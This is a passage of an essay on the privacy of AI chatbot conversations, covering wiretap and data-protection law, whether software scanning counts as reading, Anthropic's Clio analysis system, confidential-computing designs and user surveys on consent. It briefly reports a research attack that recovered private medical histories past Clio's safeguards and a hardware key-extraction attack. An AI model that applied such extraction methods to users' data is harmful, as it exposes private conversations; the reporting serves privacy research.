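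When OpenAI filed that motion, no court had found that the transfers took place as Couture describes. If the defence of consent succeeds, a court may not need to decide whether they did. A similar case against Meta, Google and the AI search company Perplexity also left the facts undecided, because the plaintiff's lawyers dropped it in May 2026, as PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports.

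### Conduits, controllers and processors

Wiretap law sorts companies into participants and outsiders, but other laws classify them differently. American health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind doctors, insurers, most pharmacies and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them. The Department of Health and Human Services exempts conduits, such as the Postal Service, couriers and internet companies that only transmit data. A conduit may hold information briefly in transit and may occasionally see some of it.

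A cloud storage company does not qualify for the exemption if it never looks at the records, or even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. The department reasons that a storage company has a lasting opportunity to look at the records, unlike a carrier, which has them only briefly. The exemption therefore depends on how long a company holds the information and what service it performs.

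An AI company that answers patients' questions for a pharmacy would not be a conduit under HIPAA even if it kept no data, because the conduit exemption covers only transmission and the company analyses each question to write a reply. The pharmacy needs a contract that limits what the AI company may do with the information. If a patient types the same question into ChatGPT at home, HIPAA does not protect it, because the rules bind neither the patient nor OpenAI in that setting.

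European data protection law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions. A company can be both at once. OpenAI, for example, is a controller for consumer ChatGPT and generally a processor for its business customers. A processor that uses the data for purposes it has chosen itself becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. The pharmacy's AI supplier would become a controller in this way if it trained its own model on customers' questions without instructions to do so.

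Unlike California's capability test, the European test depends on what the company decides to do. This makes safety monitoring hard to classify. When Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its strongest models, a bank that buys access is accepting Anthropic's condition, not instructing it to keep data. Anthropic is therefore at least arguably a controller for that monitoring, even if it is a processor for everything else.

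European law also gives the man's sister more protection, because it covers the people whom data describe, whether or not they sent a message or opened an account. The man is exempt because the law does not cover purely personal activities, but the company that supplies his agent is not. A controller that obtains data about someone from another person must tell the person the data describe, unless an exception applies, such as when doing so would take disproportionate effort. An AI provider would probably rely on that exception, since it could not practically write to everyone who appears in its users' mailboxes.

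### Reading and responsibility

Companies that only transmit messages have usually had less responsibility for them. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co.* (1999), an impostor had opened accounts with Prodigy, an early online service, in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout. The impostor sent a threatening email to a scoutmaster and posted vulgar messages on a bulletin board. Lunney sued Prodigy for defamation and lost in New York's highest court. The judges compared Prodigy's handling of email to that of a telephone company, which nobody wants or expects to supervise its subscribers' conversations. Prodigy had reserved the right to screen its bulletin boards, but this did not make it the publisher of posts it had not screened.

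Four years earlier, a trial judge in the same state had reached a different result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy had advertised its boards as suitable for families and used software and volunteers to remove offensive posts. The judge decided that a company with this much control was a publisher and was liable for a libel it had missed. A service that never looked at anything would have been safer. Congress disliked that incentive and in 1996 passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which online services are not treated as the publishers of what other people post and are protected when they remove offensive material in good faith.

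A provider that looks at messages therefore tends to become responsible for them, but a legislature can prevent this. Congress has done so only in part for AI providers, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, and the provider's own model writes the replies. *Lunney* fits no better, because Prodigy was passive and a model takes part in every exchange.

As a result, the role a provider claims in one case can hurt it in another. If OpenAI says in a privacy case that users were writing to OpenAI, it strengthens the argument that OpenAI was also replying. If it says in a case about a dangerous answer that it merely supplied a tool, users can ask why a toolmaker was reading what they wrote with it. Opposing lawyers would quote one position against the other, even though the two don't strictly contradict each other, because wiretap law and liability law define their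 terms separately.

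## Whether a machine that scans a message reads it

A provider accused of reading its users' messages can reply that only its software scanned them. This is surely true of most chats, because users send AI models millions of messages a day, far more than any team of people could read, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues noted in *Clio* (2024). If software cannot invade anyone's privacy, users can complain only about the few chats that employees open.

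### The case that only people invade privacy

In December 2005, the American public learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring communications without the usual court orders. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended the practice in a Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient (Posner, 2005). Computers searched the data for names, addresses and telephone numbers, and officers read only what the computers picked out. He thought this protected privacy because it kept most messages from human readers.

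Matthew Tokson, a legal scholar, used a similar premise to argue for protecting people from the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, and courts had begun to treat giving information to an internet company's computers as giving it to a person. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Tokson argued that people lose no privacy the law should recognise when only automated systems process their information. On this view, an email that nobody at the company has read is still private, and the police should not get it more easily because a server handled it. However, the police could also use the premise to defend running software over everyone's email and reading only the results.

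In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), the philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a theory of privacy that fits this premise. He imagines leaving a diary in a café and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If privacy meant control over one's information, the owner would have lost privacy on leaving the café. Macnish thinks the owner lost none if the stranger kept the diary shut, because privacy is lost only when someone gains access to what is inside. He assumes that a person gains this access and leaves open whether access by software counts. He concedes that if it does, intelligence agencies have violated the privacy of everyone whose messages their software searched.

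Elliott and Soifer's *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (2022) explains why a human observer might matter so much. People care how others see them, so they show one side of themselves to an employer and another to a friend. A voyeur interferes with this even if he never uses what he sees. The paper therefore gives an important role to observers who understand what they perceive. A spam filter doesn't form an opinion of the people whose messages it scans.

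Others accept that scanning is an intrusion but think it is a small one. In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* (2014), the philosopher Samir Chopra quotes a friend who compared Google's email scanning to a dog sniffing luggage, which most people mind less than a stranger rummaging through it. American courts treat dog sniffs leniently largely because the dog reveals only whether a bag contains drugs. The comparison would no longer favour scanning if the dog could list everything in the suitcase.

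### Harm without a reader

Daniel Solove, a law professor, answered Posner the same day in a post now on the TeachPrivacy blog. By Posner's reasoning, Solove wrote, the government could install cameras in people's homes as long as only computers watched. He also quoted a 2004 opinion in which Posner had said that disclosing a patient's medical record would invade privacy even if nobody could learn whose it was. Posner's two positions are compatible, because people would have read the disclosed record. But together they imply that a stranger who reads one anonymous record invades someone's privacy, while a computer that compiles a complete file under that person's name does not.

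Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, turned the reply into a dilemma:

1. A machine that analyses personal data either understands the data or does not.
2. If it does, it has breached the person's privacy.
3. If it does not, a human being has to finish the analysis, which also breaches the person's privacy.
4. The analysis therefore breaches privacy either way.

Müller supported the third step with the view of experts at the time, who thought data mining too unreliable to act on without a human investigator. AI providers' software can now refuse a request, warn a user or stop the sharing of a chat without human review, even if it understands nothing in the philosopher's sense. This leaves a gap in Müller's argument, but it offers users little reassurance, because they face the consequences whether or not a person reads their messages.

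Even when people make the final decision, software may choose whom they investigate. The European Union's system for screening airline booking records picks out passengers for the authorities to examine. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), even a very accurate system of this kind would flag far more innocent passengers than terrorists, and passengers generally don't know they are being screened.

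Posner could answer that being wrongly flagged is a harm but not an invasion of privacy. Elliott and Soifer similarly distinguish an interest in privacy itself from "security interests", such as not being robbed or refused a loan because of what someone has found out. They think most worries about AI and privacy concern security. If they are right, a scan that leaves privacy intact may still be harmful.

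Macnish reaches the same conclusion with another version of the diary story. The stranger never opens the book, but she recognises the owner as a public figure, sees the panic on his face and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He has lost no privacy, yet he is worse off than if she had read every page and said nothing. She now decides who sees the diary, as he did before, and she could profit from a decision that harms him.

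An AI provider that stores chats is in much the same position as the stranger. It could gain by using the chats for training or advertising, and its users would suffer most from a leak. Müller adds that a customer who lets a telephone company record calls for billing has not agreed to any other analysis, but that new uses are hard to prevent once a company holds the data. A program that scans a message and immediately deletes it creates much less of this danger than one that scans and stores it. Posner overlooks this difference in his sentence because he treats collection and processing as one thing.

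### What a company knows through its software

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* (2007), Chopra and Laurence White argue for extending this to software. They ask what a program can do with the information in someone's email and what the company empowers it to do, and they consider it irrelevant whether only a program has seen the email.

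Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, calls the usual defence an "automation screen" that companies and governments put between themselves and their own programs. According to Chopra's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* in The Nation, American officials used this defence after scanning messages on Harvard's network in the 1990s, Google used it for Gmail, and the NSA used it in 2013.

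This theory distinguishes cases that Posner's argument treats alike. Under it, a company learns almost nothing from a spam filter that can only move a message to another folder, but a good deal from a classifier that can open a file on the user and alert an investigator. However, the theory may harm users. If Google knows whatever its software has processed, then Gmail users have told Google everything in their mail, which weakens Tokson's argument for protecting them from the police. The theory could also make an AI provider responsible for acting on a threat that its classifier detected but no employee saw. Chopra notes that duties of confidentiality can limit what the law treats a company as knowing. European data protection law covers any processing of personal data, whether or not anyone reads it, so the question does not arise there.

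Scanning can also affect people it never directly harms. Macnish cites the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could not tell when the guard was watching and so behaved as if he always was. Someone who believes that software will flag any mention of suicide may leave it out and get worse help. This reply applies only to users who know or suspect that software scans their chats, so a provider that explains its monitoring clearly may inhibit more people than one that hides it.

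Elliott and Soifer's account suggests a further problem. Someone whose joke gets no laugh can learn from that and try to make a better impression next time. But a user whom a classifier has scored as probably violent normally doesn't see the score, so they can't learn from it or correct the impression.

### From fingerprints to human readers

"Scanning" covers tools that extract very different amounts of information, so each side of the dispute can choose an example that suits it. The law professor Orin Kerr offers a way to compare them in an article summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026). Kerr would measure a police search that filters a huge database by what the results expose to human observation, given the filter's setting, rather than by how much data passed through. The exposure can be implicit, as when a search for a phrase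 finds nothing and so shows that nobody in the database wrote it.

Fingerprint matching, which email hosts use to find known images of child abuse, extracts the least information from a message. The strictest kind of fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, and even PhotoDNA's looser kind shows the company only whether a picture matches one on its list. This is the hardest case for Posner's critics, since it would be odd to say that anyone or anything had read a photograph that did not match. But the harm depends on what the list contains. If a government added a banned pamphlet to the list, it could find everyone who owned a copy, and each match would reveal something about that person's politics.

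A keyword filter checks messages against a blocklist, so it cannot distinguish a threat to kill a neighbour from a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Someone has to look at the surrounding text, so Müller's claim that a human must finish the analysis is most convincing for this kind of filter. Keyword filters are also easy to evade. Tamkin and colleagues describe several groups of accounts that abused Claude with messages word-matching would have missed.

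Classifiers go further by estimating what a message means. Developers usually train one on texts that people have sorted, for example into threats and harmless remarks. The classifier converts a new text into numbers and calculates a score, and the system acts if the score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people.

The score is new information about the user. Even if nobody has seen it, it is a judgment on a person that the company can store and act on. Anthropic may keep safety scores for years after deleting the flagged chats, so the judgment can outlast the text that would show it was wrong. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with job applications. This is a difficult example for Posner's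 side, because the company has a damaging record of someone even though no human read the messages.

A language model can summarise a whole conversation as well as score it. It might write that a nurse checked a dose of morphine and mentioned that her marriage was ending. An employee who reads that summary learns what was most private in the chat, even though the company can truthfully say that no employee opened it. On Macnish's account, the employee has still gained access, just as the stranger would have if a friend had read the diary and told her what was in it.

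Summaries also weaken the older reassurance that computers don't understand what they scan. In 2005, Posner was thinking of programs that looked for names and telephone numbers. Müller, writing soon afterwards, treated it as almost universally agreed that computers did not understand anything. A language model can certainly report a divorce, though people can still dispute whether it understands one. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues in a post on why people feel less shy in front of machines that a cleverer eavesdropper, human or not, evaluates more information, and subtler information, which affects what it flags or retains. Chopra and White predicted in 2007 that as language processing improved, companies would become more likely to be held to know what their programs found.

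Everyone in the dispute agrees that human review is reading. A reviewer may recognise the user, remember an embarrassing detail or be upset by what is on the screen. But a reviewer may also notice that a user suspected of planning a poisoning is a novelist. A user whom software has wrongly flagged might well prefer that a person look. Ranking methods by intrusiveness alone would miss that the most intrusive method sometimes prevents an injustice.

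### Clio

Anthropic wanted to know what people use Claude for without having its staff read their chats. In 2024, its researchers described Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which works in five steps:

1. A model goes through each conversation and writes a brief answer to a question, such as what the user wanted done. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages, directly.
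2. Another program converts each answer into numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio arranges thousands of these groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or a branching list.

To protect privacy, Anthropic instructs the models that write Clio's brief answers and group summaries to leave out private information. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any finished summary that still contains private details. Anthropic's definition of private details includes anything that could identify a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people.

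Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. They then ran Clio on a million chats and found, among other things, that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and that conversations in Japanese were unusually likely to be about caring for elderly people.

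On Posner's view, none of this invades anyone's privacy. Clio also does fairly well under Chopra and White's test, since it is allowed to pass on only what large groups of users have in common. If its safeguards work, Anthropic learns that many users ask about caring for their parents, but not who they are.

The low cost of this kind of analysis is less comforting. One run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Müller recalls that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, steamed open letters by hand and never managed to check all the outgoing mail, because the work took too many people. Language models remove that limit. A company or government could produce summaries of individuals just as cheaply by leaving out the grouping.

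Anthropic removes some of the safeguards when it uses Clio to look for abuse. In these runs, Clio keeps small groups, skips the final check for private details, and can link its results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them. Whether Clio is a statistical survey or an investigator's tool therefore depends on its settings and on who sees the output, which is consistent with Kerr's argument.

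Clio could also miss a single catastrophic request because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and it cannot determine a user's intent with certainty. It does not offer a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and on testing.

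*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested the safeguards on a local copy of the system with artificial medical chats, and showed that a determined outsider could recover the medical history in up to 65% of the chats targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and it published some of the resulting summaries. Outside auditors reported that they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers with the opportunities and motives that the pilot creates. Their experiment does not show that anyone has attacked the real system, but it does show that a promise that no employee reads your chats does not guarantee that nobody can learn what you wrote.

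### Designs in which the provider cannot read

With Clio, the original chats remain on servers that Anthropic controls, and users have to trust its rules about who may open them. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The server's processor keeps the data it is working on in protected memory, encrypted with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who logs in to the server sees only scrambled data.

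The user also needs to know which program is running inside. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a published program. It sends the prompt only if they match, and encrypts it so that only that program can open it. This remote proof is called attestation. If the published program deletes each prompt after replying and keeps no log of the text, the user has better evidence of deletion than a privacy policy provides.

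Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. Apple built the servers around its own chips and gave administrators no way to log in and inspect a request. The phone will encrypt a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and another company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address. The servers delete the request after answering it. Apple publishes the software so that security researchers can examine it, and pays them for finding serious flaws.

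Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in a sealed environment. It was first used for Pixel phone features, such as summaries of voice recordings, and not for the Gemini chatbot. NCC Group, a security firm that examined the system for Google, concluded that it strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. That exception is large, but the finding means that an engineer acting alone could not open a user's prompt.

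Confer, created by Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, applies the idea to an entire chatbot. The model runs in protected hardware, and the user's device checks the server's software against published code. Confer also stores past chats, but encrypts them with keys that only the user's devices hold, so it cannot read the stored copies. An ordinary email host could not store mail this way and still search and filter it for customers.

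### What the seal restores

These systems give users something close to the sealed envelope that the Supreme Court protected in 1878. The user seals the message so that the company carrying it can't read it but can still provide the service. A court that demanded the text would get scrambled data or nothing. The usage record may stay visible, like the outside of an envelope, though Apple's relay hides part of it.

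They also meet the objections to machine scanning better than Posner's argument does. Software still processes every word, but the company has either no stored text to look at later or only text it cannot decrypt. The program inside the hardware cannot pass on what it extracts, so by Chopra and White's test the company does not know that information.

However, a letter writer buys an envelope from a stationer, while users of these systems get the equivalent protection from the company they want to keep out, or from its suppliers. They have to trust the maker of the chip and the app on their phone, which handles the text before encrypting it and could send a copy elsewhere. Attestation proves which program is running, but someone competent still has to check that the program does what the company claims, and most users will rely on researchers they don't know to do that.

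Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD processors. The company that runs a data centre could get this access far more easily than a burglar, and the hardware is supposed to keep that company out.

### Checking for misuse inside the hardware

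A provider that cannot read prompts cannot investigate them. If a user asks for help with a poison, no reviewer can open the chat to see whether the user is a toxicologist. The company also cannot study real attacks to improve its classifiers, or report an illegal image it never sees. It may miss attacks spread over many requests, which is why Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its most capable models.

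Some checks can run inside the protected hardware. A classifier there can examine the prompt and the reply and block a dangerous answer without sending a report to anyone. The hardware could also keep an encrypted record of an account's recent requests and check it for repeated attempts. In principle, even Clio could run there and release only summaries of large groups of conversations. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a related compromise that reports a problem without including the text.

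Every signal that leaves the hardware reveals a little about what users wrote. A report that an account has asked about nerve agents reveals much more than a monthly count of blocked requests. Users could apply Kerr's measure and judge each signal by what an employee could infer from it, but only if the provider published the rules for sending signals. Detailed rules would also help attackers avoid triggering them. The provider could keep the classifier secret and publish only its fingerprint. Users would then know that everyone was getting the same classifier, but not what it detects.

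Mistakes are harder to correct as well. On an ordinary service, a reviewer can open a flagged chat and clear the user. If the scan runs inside sealed hardware, a nurse who is wrongly blocked would have to either accept the block or show the company her conversation. That is a real drawback, but the choice is hers, and a provider could promise to do nothing beyond blocking the reply unless the user asked for a review.

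How much a provider gives up by not reading chats also depends on the model. Confer uses models that anyone can download, so an attacker barred from Confer could run a similar one on rented computers without monitoring. Reading Confer's chats would therefore prevent relatively little harm. The case for keeping some ability to investigate is stronger for a model that only one company can run and that can do more damage than any public one. Even then, it supports examining only the chats that trigger a serious warning, not keeping the rest readable by staff.

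## What users expect and whether notice settles it

Most people use ordinary chat services rather than ones that run in sealed hardware. The providers of these services can read what users type and have published documents saying so. A provider can therefore argue that its users should expect monitoring because it warned them, but that argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "expect".

### Two senses of expectation

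When people say how much privacy they expect, they may mean what they think will happen or what they think they are owed. A teacher who tells a class "I expect silence" means the second, and may be quite sure that there will be noise. Similarly, users may think a company will read their messages and also think it has no right to.

Suppose a gym puts up a sign saying that it films the changing rooms. Members who read the sign will predict that the gym will film them, but that doesn't give the gym a right to do it. If it did, any company could abolish its customers' privacy by announcing that they had none.

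The distinction sometimes favours the provider. A man who has never heard of classifiers may be confident that nobody will notice when he asks a chatbot how to poison his brother, but his ignorance does not entitle him to secrecy. Surveys of what users know therefore cannot show by themselves what a provider is permitted to do, though they can show whether users have agreed to it.

Notice still matters. If a shop puts up a sign about the camera over its till, customers who walk in have little to complain about. But the sign is enough because the shop has a good reason to film the till, customers do nothing very private there, and they can shop elsewhere. None of these conditions holds for the changing-room camera, even though its sign gives the same warning.

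### A survey of 300 ChatGPT users

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), by Tran, Lu and colleagues at the University of Washington and Rutgers University, reports a survey of 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Respondents classified 14 kinds of personal information, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, about as sensitive as their browsing history, and less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. This is a difficulty for the view that an AI provider owes its users less care than an email host does.

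Respondents also worried about the privacy of their ChatGPT conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, they gave an average of 64 to a statement that they had privacy concerns and 40 to a statement that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

Despite this gap, people may care about privacy as much as they say. Disclosing something to get an answer shows only that the person wanted the answer. A patient who confides in a doctor, for example, doesn't show any willingness to let the doctor tell the neighbours. Some people have also given up on protecting their privacy. One participant in *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 British users, remarked that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

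The experimental part of the American survey asked what would make sharing acceptable. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations had gone to someone else. The researchers varied seven details at random:

- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer, a big technology company or a government agency
- the country where the recipient was based
- the purpose, such as training AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism
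- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had agreed in advance, had merely been told, or did not know
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether software had removed identifying details

Respondents rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings of each kind. Appropriateness averaged 38 out of 100. Only agreement or awareness, anonymity and the removal of identifying details measurably affected the ratings. For a scenario in which an American hospital used the chats to improve people's experience with AI, the researchers' statistical model predicted an appropriateness score of only about 41 with all these safeguards and about 34 with none.

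These respondents distinguished between the two kinds of expectation. They doubted that their chats would stay private but still considered it inappropriate to share them.

Tran and colleagues conclude that asking people in advance matters most. Their figures do not quite support this, because scenarios in which users had been told scored about the same as those in which they had agreed. Both scored about four points higher than scenarios in which users did not know, so notice helped, but the sharing was still far from acceptable.

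On average, respondents were willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations to personalise its replies (63 out of 100). This was the only use of their chats they accepted, and it kept the chats inside the chatbot and helped the person who wrote them. They were lukewarm about using their chats to improve search results or product recommendations, and opposed to using them to improve their social media. They were also unwilling to give the chatbot their search history (35), access to their device (21) or their email (17), even when offered a subscription worth $200 a month.

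The survey's sample overrepresented men, Democrats and graduates relative to the American population. None of the scenarios involved a provider's own staff checking a flagged chat for danger, so the results are more informative about sharing and training than about safety monitoring. The results also don't establish that people are indifferent to who receives their chats or why, because the analysis measured the average effect of each detail across random combinations. For example, people may find a hospital a suitable recipient for assessing mental health but not for personalising ads, and these reactions could cancel out in the average.

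### What users know about training and human review

In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, 91% of participants thought it possible that a company's staff might read a user's chats, but only 40% had heard of this. While 76% had heard of chats being used for training, just 29% knew that they could opt out, and 7% had done so. When the researchers showed them an opt-out setting, 36% wrongly thought that using it would make the model forget what it had already learned from their chats.

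*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) found much lower awareness of training among 906 British people who used chatbots at least weekly. In mid-2024, 36% knew that companies could use their inputs to improve a model, and 54% did not know whether this happened. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. The gap may come from how the surveys asked about training. Malki and colleagues suspect that many of their participants had only a vague idea that companies use data to improve their apps and did not understand how a model learns from text.

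A more recent American poll had similar results. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 adults, including people who do not use AI, what they knew about chatbots. Of these, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 43% knew none of the six other facts listed, which included human review. DuckDuckGo offers a rival chatbot that it promotes as private, so it benefits from alarming results.

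People can also predict roughly what will happen to their data without knowing the details. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women who had asked AI about sexual and reproductive health. Seventeen believed that their chats went mainly to the company behind the chatbot, for purposes such as training and moderation. Yet all 18 were unsure how companies collected, processed, shared or deleted their data. A provider could say that these women expected monitoring, but it would be harder to say what they had agreed to.

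### Whether the user has consented

A provider that relies on its published terms is making the following argument:

1. The user saw the notice.
2. The user understood it.
3. The notice was specific about what the provider would do with the message.
4. The user could have refused at a tolerable cost.
5. The user went ahead anyway, and so consented.

Callers to a support line can hardly miss a recorded warning, but email customers usually accept the terms once, when they open an account, and most chatbot terms work the same way. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American chatbot users, recruited mainly through social media and acquaintances, whether they reviewed privacy policies. The average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate how much of these policies they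 read.

A warning on the screen has a better chance of being noticed than a privacy policy. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), an analysis of users' online posts, quotes someone who remembered the notice about human reviewers in Google's Bard (now Gemini) and advised others not to enter anything private. Other users complained that ChatGPT had no such warning. A few posts cannot show how many people notice a warning, but they show that some people remember one and act on it.

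A recorded announcement is easy to understand, apart from the double meaning of "training". Email terms are longer, and Judge Koh found that Google's had not made its advertising scans clear. For chatbots, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 28 documents that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. The Stanford researchers needed six documents to cover ChatGPT alone. In nearly every case, a company described some practices only in a help page or a separate notice, not in its main privacy policy. The researchers found it hard to piece the rules together and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the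 other pages.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, they had to infer this from a message in its chatbot, because its privacy policies did not mention AI training. They also found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Like Christakis, they studied companies' written statements, not their conduct, and companies have since changed some of their terms. But Amazon's customers can hardly have understood and accepted a basic practice that trained researchers had to infer.

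Even a short warning can be too vague. The woman suing SoundHound had heard that the restaurant call would be recorded, but says nobody told her that another company would use it. NuVox's email contract was more specific, limiting access to the purposes of operating and protecting the service. Chatbot terms cover many more uses, often in vague language. Meta's policy, for instance, allows it to keep information for "as long as we need it" for purposes that include providing its products. A participant in the British survey complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

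Clearer drafting would not entirely solve this, because users may accept the terms before they know what they will be letting a reviewer read. Someone who phones an airline about a lost suitcase knows what the call will be about when the monitoring warning plays. But someone who accepts a chatbot's terms to plan a holiday may use the same account two years later to write about a bankruptcy.

Monitoring is usually easiest to refuse on a support line, where the caller can hang up and write a letter instead. General Telephone's customers could stay on the line and have the recorder disconnected. An email user can switch hosts, but moving years of mail and telling everyone the new address takes some effort.

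Chatbot users give up more by refusing some uses of their data than others. OpenAI's users can opt out of training without losing their chat history, but they have to find the setting, and most people leave defaults alone. King and colleagues also object to the setting's label, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about turning it off. Google's users give up more by opting out, and the researchers could not find a clear way to opt out in Meta's documents. Companies exclude business customers' chats from training by default, so they can provide the service without training on users' chats. That makes it harder to justify making consumers give something up when they refuse.

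Switching to a rival is only a partial answer, because privacy promises can change. Some participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbot use for mental health, chose Claude over ChatGPT because Anthropic then promised not to link data across sessions. Anthropic trained on consumer chats only with the user's permission until 2025, when it made training the default.

Human review of flagged chats is among the hardest uses of user content to defend on the basis of consent, because people with ordinary consumer accounts can opt out of safety monitoring only by leaving. But a provider can defend it on other grounds. A shop does not need a suspected thief's permission to check its camera footage, as long as it has good reason to suspect theft and looks only at the relevant footage. The same reasoning can justify reviewing a chat about poisoning, but not training on users'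 chats, because training is not a response to anything dangerous the user has done.

Notice is useful even when it does not produce consent. It helps people decide what to type, and it gives regulators and journalists a promise they can check. But providers should not use it to shift responsibility for privacy onto users. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, as saying that telling people to keep sensitive facts to themselves is not enough while the product keeps prompting them to share.

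### Following one disclosure

If notice cannot settle what users are entitled to, one alternative is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's standard of contextual integrity. It defines privacy as the movement of information in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy. Tran and colleagues list five features of any such movement: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with permission or under a court order. Changing one feature can make a proper flow improper. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about a drinking problem, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer.

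Suppose that after three years sober, a woman tells a chatbot she has drunk a bottle of wine and asks how to tell her husband. Her message may go to five recipients.

She sent the message to the model to get help, and the model uses it to help her. This fits the norms of any setting where she might have said the same thing, whether to a friend, a counsellor or a helpline. Saving the chat so she can return to it also fits, provided she can delete it.

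Suppose she adds that her family would be better off without her, and software flags the chat for a safety reviewer. A helpline caller in danger would probably accept that a supervisor might listen, and a reviewer who checks whether the chatbot responded safely is doing something similar. The information flow becomes improper if the reviewer reads on out of curiosity, or if the company uses the flag as an excuse to study the user's marriage.

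When her message is used for training, it helps to build a product for other people. The nearest familiar practice may be teaching medicine from case histories, where doctors normally ask the patient's permission or disguise the details. The survey respondents wanted much the same safeguards. Yet of the six companies that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training on them. Even then, people who know her might recognize her from the story of a relapse.

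A counsellor who sold news of a client's relapse to a wine merchant for advertising would betray the client's trust. Under contextual integrity, a chatbot company creates a new flow of information, with a new purpose, when the part that answers questions passes a fact to the part that chooses ads, even if the company can reply that advertisers never see the conversation. The company might also infer the fact without the user stating it. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King describes a hypothetical scenario she considers realistic, in which someone asks for low-sugar recipes, the company classes the person as having a health problem, ads for medication follow, and the information eventually reaches an insurer.

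Drinking wine is legal, but suppose a court has ordered her to stay sober after a drunk-driving conviction. If the provider volunteered her message to the police, it would break a norm that most counsellors observe. A warrant would change the conditions under which the information was passed on, and so would a message saying she was about to drive her children to school. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that chats lack the legal protections of clinical care, so she may be relying on a norm that the law does not enforce for her.

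### When a practice is too new to have norms

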